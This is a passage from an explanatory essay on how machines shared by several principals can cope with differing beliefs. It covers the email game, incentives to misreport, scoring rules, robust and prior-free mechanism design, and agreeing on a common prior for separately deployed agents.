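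Even near-agreement may not be enough for a machine that runs for years. Suppose Alice and Bob get within ten points, at 55% and 45% for each day's cake, and treat the cakes as independent. If Alice is right, her weight will typically be 1,000 times his after about 345 cakes. Getting within one point would delay this until about 34,500 cakes, but would also raise the bound on messages a hundredfold.

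### When messages go missing

The protocols above mostly assume that every message arrives. If messages can go missing, no number of them will create common knowledge. Suppose Alice emails her forecast to Bob, he confirms that he received it, she confirms that she received his confirmation, and so on. Whoever sent the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, so there is always some level at which one of them doesn't know what the other knows.

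The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that this can matter even when the chain is very long. In a version of his electronic mail game with invented numbers, two governments can each cut the link between their networks or carry on as normal. During an attack, each gets 10 if both cut the link, but a government that cuts it alone loses 20, and one that carries on gets nothing. If there is no attack, each gets 10 if both carry on, and a government that cuts the link alone again loses 20. There is a 30% chance of an attack, and only the first government can detect one. If it does, its computer emails the other government's computer, and the two computers keep sending automatic confirmations until a message goes missing, which happens to one message in a hundred.

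If the second government receives nothing, there is almost certainly no attack, so it carries on. If the first government reports an attack and receives no confirmation, either the report or the confirmation was lost. The report is slightly more likely to have been lost, because a confirmation can be lost only if the report arrived. Acting would therefore give the first government an expected loss of about 5 at best, so it carries on too. The same reasoning applies to the second government when its confirmation goes unanswered, and so on for every length of exchange. Even after fifty messages, when both governments know about the attack, neither acts.

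The confirmations cause this failure. Suppose the computers send only the first report. If the second government acts whenever the report arrives, the first government's expected payoff from acting during an attack is 9.7 (a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 20). When the second government receives the report, it knows there is an attack and that the first government will act. Cooperation is now possible, though the governments could still fail to cooperate if each expected the other to do nothing.

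After that single report arrives, the attack is *common 99%-belief*. Each government is at least 99% sure of it, at least 99% sure that both are that sure, and so on without end. Automatic confirmations add layers of knowledge but weaken the common belief, because whoever sent the last message thinks it more likely than not that the message went missing.

Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, credit Dov Monderer and Dov Samet with showing that people who have this kind of common belief must still approximately agree. The 2026 paper proves a similar result with its own measure, which has two margins of error. One limits the error each person makes in recognising some event, and the other limits how often the fact in question fails to hold when that event occurs. Together, the margins limit how far apart two people's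 probabilities can be. Like Aumann's theorem, this result assumes a common prior.

Suppose a baker picks one of 100 cakes at random, of which numbers 1 to 49 and number 99 are red. Alice can tell only whether it is number 100, and Bob can tell only whether it is number 99. If it is one of the first 98, Alice gives red a 50.5% chance and Bob gives it 49.5%. These forecasts aren't common knowledge, because Alice can't rule out number 99, which would have made Bob certain of red. But each is about 99% sure that the cake is one of the first 98, and their forecasts differ by only one percentage point.

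Missing messages are usually a manageable problem for principals about to sign a contract, since they can meet in one room and read their forecasts aloud. If the contract takes effect only when both have signed, a principal who signs alone loses nothing, unlike a government that cuts the link alone. The danger returns if one side has to act first, for example by dismantling its own system before the shared one is running.

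Misunderstanding is harder to fix. Critch told Filan that real people fall far short of Aumann's assumptions. He thinks they score more like 0.3 than 0.99, where the theorem requires 1. These figures are only illustrative, but if he is right, theorems about near-common knowledge will be little help until negotiators have spent much longer checking what their words mean.

### Reasons to misreport

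Honesty is a separate problem, because each principal may gain by lying about what they would do if the talks failed. Critch gives the example of Alice exaggerating her alternative so that Bob will concede more weight to her. Suppose they are about to sign the original cake bet, worth 27 to each, and Alice falsely claims she could get 28 elsewhere. The Pareto optimal policy that gives her 28 is worth 22.5 to Bob. If his own alternative is worth 20, he will accept, so she will gain 1 unit and he will lose 4.5. If his alternative is worth 24, he will refuse, even though the original bet was better for both of them than no deal.

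Critch also expects principals to misstate their beliefs so that the machine's decisions seem to matter more to them. A government that wants the guard to protect its banks could claim to expect heavy attacks on them. He suggests starting from the economic literature on honest reporting, including work by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. In 1983 they proved that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, and it isn't clear in advance that they should trade, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy.

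A *scoring rule* can reward honest forecasts. Suppose the designer charges each principal a fee proportional to the squared distance between their forecast and the truth, counting red as 1 and green as 0. If Alice's real probability is p and she submits x, her expected squared error is

(x − p)² + p(1 − p)

She controls only the first term, which is zero if she tells the truth.

The fee has to outweigh what Alice could gain by lying. If Bob submits his real 10%, Alice's best lie is just under 55%, which raises her expected utility from 27 to 29. It also raises her expected squared error by about 0.12, so a fee of a little over 16 units of utility per unit of squared error is enough to deter her. If she tells the truth, she expects a fee of about 1.5, which leaves her with 25.5, still better than an even split.

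But if Alice expects Bob to submit 50%, she can gain 2 units by misreporting her forecast as just under 75%. Deterring this smaller lie takes a fee of about 89. Even an honest forecast then costs about 8 units, which is more than the 7 that the honest bet adds to an even split. Alice and Bob could pay the fees to each other so that nothing is lost, but that would be another bet on the colour of the cake.

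Scoring rules work only for questions that later events will settle. They can't test a claim about who is behind the attacks if that never becomes clear, or about what a party would have done without a deal. And if the agreement concerns control of a very powerful AI system, two governments may not be able to pay a fee large enough to matter.

Evidence that the other side can check reduces the need for fees. If Alice has a signed note from her neighbour, Bob can refuse to sign until he sees it. If she won't show it, he can infer that it may not support her case, since she would probably show it if it did.

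Getting the parties to reveal their alternatives is harder, because whoever does so first is at a disadvantage. If Alice proves that she could get only 20 elsewhere, Bob can insist on a policy worth barely more than that to her and about 28.5 to him. They could avoid this by giving their documents to a referee who opens both sets or neither. The referee can confirm that a government's intelligence reports are genuine, but may be unable to tell whether the government has handed over all of them.

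## Designs that do not need common knowledge of beliefs

If a referee can't tell whether a government has handed over all its files, the referee can't promise the principals that they know each other's real beliefs. The principals could choose a design that works without that knowledge. One kind of design ignores beliefs, another replaces them with track records, and a third has the principals agree on a prior for their machines to use.

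### Rules that work whatever the parties believe

Robert Wilson, who wrote *The theory of syndicates*, argued in 1987 that game theorists assume too much common knowledge. Bidders in an auction may have common knowledge of its rules, but many models also assume common knowledge of the probabilities each bidder assigns to the others' preferences and information, which bidders rarely have. Wilson thought the theory would come closer to reality only if economists kept weakening such assumptions. Economists call this the *Wilson doctrine*, and many read it as a demand for rules that don't depend on details a designer is unlikely to know. Wilson agrees with that demand, though he was surprised to be credited with it.

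In the 1980s, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved a result that depends on knowledge real sellers don't have. If a seller knows exactly how each buyer's beliefs about the other buyers depend on what the item is worth to that buyer, the seller can add side bets on the other buyers' bids and usually take almost all the profit the buyers would have made from their private information.

A more robust design starts with an outcome rule, which specifies what the machine will do for each combination of the principals' reports. The rule is *ex post incentive compatible* if neither principal could gain by lying about their private information when the other is honest, whatever information the two have. Honesty would then be best even for a principal who knew the other's private information.

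*Robust Mechanism Design*, by Bergemann and Morris, examines when a rule must meet this standard to work under every possible set of beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs. According to the paper, it must if each combination of private information has exactly one acceptable outcome. The published version of 2005 adds that a rule can sometimes work under all beliefs without meeting the standard when payments must balance, so that whatever one party pays another receives. It also covers the case in which each party's private information affects only their own utility, where the standard requires honesty to be best even if the others lie.

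The simplest robust rule for the cake is to halve it whatever anyone says. Alice and Bob each get 20 for certain, and neither can gain by lying. But if they hold their opposite 90% forecasts, each gives up a bet they value at 27.

Alice and Bob can sometimes keep the 27. The designer can write down the original bet and privately ask each of them to accept or refuse it. The robot bets if both accept and halves the cake otherwise. Alice should accept if she gives red a probability of at least two-thirds, and Bob should accept if he gives it at most one-third, so both accept if her probability is 90% and his is 10%. If neither would change their forecast on learning that the other had accepted, neither can gain from a dishonest answer or needs to know the other's probability.

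This works only if the forecasts are stable. If Alice and Bob share a prior and their forecasts come from two equally reliable neighbours, each should refuse the bet after working out what the other's acceptance would reveal. No rule can then make both of them better off than halving does, because no policy can give them more than 40 in total.

Another drawback is that the designer must fix the terms in advance. Suppose Alice is only 60% sure of red while Bob is still 90% sure of green. She refuses the bet, so the robot halves the cake. Both would have preferred the earlier deal, in which the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to halve a green cake or give it all to Bob. The designer could offer that deal whenever Alice refuses the first bet, but then she would also refuse the first bet when she was 90% sure of red, because the second deal is worth more to her, at 28.

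These rules still require some common knowledge. The principals must know what the machine will do with their answers, and the designer must know which kinds of private information are possible and how they affect each principal's utility. Under the ex post standard, each principal must also expect the other to be honest.

A design that ignores everyone's beliefs also works poorly for an agent that must respond to what it observes. For example, two governments could program their shared network-defense agent to spend half its time on banks and half on power stations, whatever alarms it received. They would never need to compare forecasts, but the agent would not protect either of them well.

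### Guarantees about regret

A machine can respond to what it sees without starting from a prior. Suppose a robot goes to one of two depots each morning to look for a parcel. Over 100 days, the parcel is at the first depot 60 times, and the robot chooses the right depot 57 times. It would have found three more parcels by always going to the first depot. The robot's *regret* is this shortfall compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, an average of 0.03 parcels a day.

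A method is *no-regret* if its average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows, however the parcels are placed. Computer scientists have several such methods, and none needs a prior.

Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, use regret to remove the common prior from a standard problem in economics, where a principal sets terms and a second party, the agent, responds to them with its own goals in mind. Their main example is a drug company that designs clinical trials and a regulator that sees the results. The company wants every drug approved, while the regulator wants to approve good drugs and reject bad ones.

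Suppose the company and the regulator both believe that a third of new drugs are good. Without a trial, the regulator would approve nothing. With a trial that always revealed the truth, it would approve a third of the drugs. The company does best with a trial that recommends approval for every good drug and, at random, for half the bad ones. A recommended drug is then as likely to be good as bad, so the regulator is just willing to approve it, and two-thirds of all drugs are approved.

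This trial depends heavily on the shared prior. If the regulator started at 30%, a recommendation would raise its probability that a drug is good only to 46%, and it would reject every drug. The company could protect itself by recommending 42% of the bad drugs instead of half. It would then expect approval for 61% of drugs instead of 67%. But a regulator that started at 30% would approve the recommended drugs, because a recommendation would raise its probability to just over 50%.

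Camara and colleagues turn this kind of safety margin into a general method. The company and the regulator handle a long series of drugs, and both learn each drug's true quality after the decision. The company keeps a calibrated forecast of quality, treats it as if it were a shared prior, and chooses a trial that will still work fairly well if the regulator makes small mistakes. The company ignores the regulator's past decisions, so the regulator can't get better trials for later drugs by being difficult about earlier ones.

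The company's regret is how much worse it does than with the best fixed trial, taking into account how the regulator would have responded to that trial. Leaving out constants and some rounding errors, the guarantee has the form

company's regret ≤ margin + (regulator's regret + forecast error) / margin

A wider margin costs the company more on every drug but makes mistakes less harmful. The best margin is about the square root of the sum in brackets. If that sum is 0.01, the margin should be about 0.1 and the bound is about 0.2. As the series gets longer, the company can narrow the margin, and its regret goes to zero if the regulator's does.

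This guarantee requires assumptions about the regulator. Camara and colleagues prove that, for any method the company uses, some possible regulator would leave the company with lasting regret. Even a no-regret regulator can do this if it knows more than the company and uses its knowledge only when the company picks certain trials, because it can waste much of that advantage and still have no regret. They therefore hold the regulator to a stricter standard, under which it must make full use of any information that its behaviour reveals, including how it would have behaved if the company had chosen other trials.

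Even then, the company's regret need not vanish if the regulator may be better informed. The company has to guard against anything the regulator might know, and the safest trial in this example is one that reveals everything. If a third of the drugs are good, the company can count on approval for only a third of all its drugs, which is half the share it could get approved if the two had a shared prior and no private information.

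### What the guarantee costs

Calibrated forecasts become hard to produce when there are many possible states of the world. If we round probabilities to the nearest 10%, there are 11 possible forecasts over two states and 92,378 over ten. The method requires each of these forecasts to be right on average over the times it is made, which takes a very long record.

Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, greatly reduce this burden. They require forecasts to be right on average only within groups of rounds that matter for a decision, such as the rounds in which the forecast leads the principal to offer a particular contract and recommend a particular action. Their bound on regret grows linearly with the number of states, whereas the earlier bound grew exponentially.

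Collina, Roth and Shao also deal with near-ties. Suppose an investor offers a fund manager a share of the returns. Working hard brings in £80 on average and costs the manager £10 in effort, while shirking brings in £30 and costs nothing. With a 20% share, the manager gets £6 either way. The investor keeps £64 if the manager works but only £24 if not, so a tiny error in anyone's beliefs could cost the investor £40. Raising the share to 22% makes working £1 better for the manager and still leaves the investor with £62.40. They prove that a small increase is always enough to make contracts of this kind stable, but that some other problems have no stable solution. For those, they need an extra assumption about how closely the two parties' interests align.

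For contracts that pay a fixed share, the bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds. Halving the bound therefore takes 256 times as many rounds. If utilities range from −1 to 1 and we ignore constants and logarithms, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes 100 million rounds.

Collina, Roth and Shao assume that the agent has no regret, even when we look separately at the rounds with each contract, recommendation and action, and that it has no secret information that helps it predict the state of the world. Together these assumptions are weaker than a shared prior, and an agent can satisfy both by following the principal's recommendations. Collina, Roth and Shao also prove that the first assumption is not enough by itself. But the second excludes cases like Alice and Bob's private tips from neighbours, so methods of this kind can do without a common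 prior but don't solve the problem of private evidence.

The principal must also know the agent's utilities, the agent must see the terms before acting, and both must learn what happened after every round. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (2025) studies a principal who doesn't know in advance how the agents will respond to incentives. Any method can then incur regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even with only two types of agent and three options.

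*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) gives an example in which the principal and the agents may disagree about the prior. The principal's average regret can approach zero if the agents follow advice whenever it is in their interest. No policy can achieve this under a looser standard of reasonable behaviour that allows every agent to pick the same option forever.

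### Several principals at once

The 2020 and 2023 guarantees apply to settings with one principal and one agent. A shared agent has several principals, and nobody seems to have proved a comparable result for principals who disagree about the facts.

The right benchmark is also unclear. Alice's favourite fixed policy gives her every cake, and Bob's gives him every cake. Each policy is worth 30 a day to the person it favours, but a cake is worth at most 40 to the two of them together, so their regrets against these benchmarks must add up to at least 20 a day.

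It would be fairer to compare what each principal gets with what an even split would give them, but a guarantee that both will do nearly that well rules out regular betting. If the robot does something other than halve the cake on a fraction *f* of days, the average total is at most 40 − 10*f*. For each principal to get at least 20 − *r* on average, *f* can't be more than *r*/5. If *r* is 0.5, the robot can bet on at most one day in ten, and this fraction falls to zero as *r* does.

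This conflict arises because regret measures what actually happens, while the 27s are what Alice and Bob each expect under their own incompatible beliefs. A regret guarantee would therefore protect Bob from losing nearly everything over a long series of cakes, but it would not give Alice and Bob the policy they both prefer when they sign.

In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat different goals for a language model, such as being helpful and being harmless, as principals who compete to influence each word the model produces. Each principal can reward the model for choosing certain words, up to a limit set by the user's weight for that goal. The model then balances the total reward against staying close to its original behaviour. Chen and colleagues prove that this game has a unique equilibrium policy. The principals disagree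 about what is desirable, but the model does not need to combine different beliefs about the world.

In *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026), several principals contract with one agent and know only the average outcome of each level of effort. This reduces what the principals must know about the world, but the theorem does not establish whether they can reach a robust equilibrium in which all of them use linear contracts.

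Alternatively, the designer could set the terms and have Alice and Bob respond. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) studies a principal who learns the utilities of several no-regret agents by offering them payments and sending them signals. A designer might use a similar method to learn how much Alice and Bob each like cake. The designer would still need a way to decide what to do when their forecasts differ.

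### Choosing a prior by agreement

Alice and Bob could also buy a robot each, and then each robot would need beliefs about the other. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020), Jesse Clifton considers several principals who deploy separate AI agents, which may have private information about their goals, abilities or commitments. The usual way to predict their behavior assumes a common prior over that information. Clifton argues that agents built by different principals will not have a common prior by default, and may not have common knowledge of each other's priors either. He calls the task of giving them a common prior the *prior selection problem*.

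Clifton points out that many priors may be reasonable, especially for a machine whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. There may therefore be room to select a belief, even though people normally change their beliefs because of evidence. Evidence may also not settle the choice, because it is hard to learn from observation what another agent privately knows or intends.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's robots have to divide a cake cut into ten slices, and each principal cares only about how many slices they get. Each robot can hold out for eight slices or concede. If only one holds out, it gets eight and the other gets two. If both concede, they get five each, and if both hold out, they ruin the cake. *Resolute* robots always hold out, while *flexible* ones do whatever they expect to be best. A flexible robot should hold out only if it thinks the other is less than 60%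 likely to hold out too.

Suppose both robots are in fact flexible. The table shows how the result depends on their priors.

| Chance that each robot is resolute | What the two flexible robots do | Slices for Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree on 80% for Alice's and 20% for Bob's | Only Bob's concedes | 8 and 2 |
| Both agree on 70% for each | Both concede | 5 and 5 |
| Both agree on 20% for each | Either might concede | Not settled by the prior |
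| Each puts the other at 20% and thinks the other puts it at 80% | Both hold out | 0 and 0 |

In the last row, Alice's robot thinks Bob's is probably flexible and will not risk holding out. It expects 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 slices from holding out and 4.4 from conceding. Bob's robot reasons the same way about Alice's. Neither has miscalculated, but their beliefs about each other's resolve are incompatible.

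The third row shows another problem Clifton discusses. Even with the same prior, the robots may have several equilibria to choose from, and they can ruin the cake if each plays its part in a different one. An agreement on a prior may therefore also need to specify how to choose an equilibrium.

Clifton's own example is a threat. Suppose the target would lose 30 by giving in and 100 if attacked. It should give in only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the threatener is committed to attacking. Now suppose the target puts this chance at 20%, but a committed threatener thinks the target puts it at 50%. The threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and the attack goes ahead. With a shared prior, the threatener would know whether the threat would work and would make it only if it would. This prevents the attack, but it can still favour the threatener, because the target gives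 in if the shared prior is 50%.

Clifton suggests that principals could agree in advance on how to calculate the prior, at least for disputes that might lead to serious conflict. They could choose a measure of how well a probability fits the data that both agents have seen, and have both agents use the probability that fits best. For example, if robots like Alice's and Bob's had held out in 28 of 40 comparable disputes, both might adopt a prior of 70%, and they would then divide the cake equally. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs instead would encourage lying. In the threat example, the target would want to understate its belief that the threatener is committed.

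This procedure gives the agents common knowledge of one set of numbers without requiring the principals to believe those numbers. But each principal must be able to check that the other has installed the procedure, and they must agree on which past disputes are comparable. The two agents may also understand the game they are playing differently, a broader problem that Clifton leaves for later.

A commenter on the post objected that principals who could coordinate this well would deploy one agent, and that even if they had to deploy two, they could give both the same prior. On this view, the problem arises only when the agents don't know enough about whom they are dealing with. Clifton had already noted that a single agent would remove the problem of enforcing an agreement, but thought it unclear how likely the principals were to build one. Another commenter argued that separate agents may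 be unavoidable, or even desirable, because they avoid a single point of failure and keep power from concentrating in one principal's hands. This commenter also suggested that principals might be able to coordinate on a few things in advance but not on every situation their agents could face.

The objection is convincing for two people sharing a cake, because they could simply instruct one robot to divide it equally. It is less convincing for two governments, which might trust a narrow procedure for emergencies long before they trusted one machine to run everything.

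Different priors can also prevent the principals from agreeing to share an agent. If Alice and Bob believe what their robots believe in the last row, each expects 6.4 slices from separate robots, and no division of ten slices can give both of them that much. They would also reject an agreed prior of 70%, because by their own beliefs each would expect only 4.4 slices from it. Alice would accept either agreement if she knew that Bob's robot would also hold out, because her own robot could then get at most two slices. To know that, she has to find out what Bob believes about her robot.
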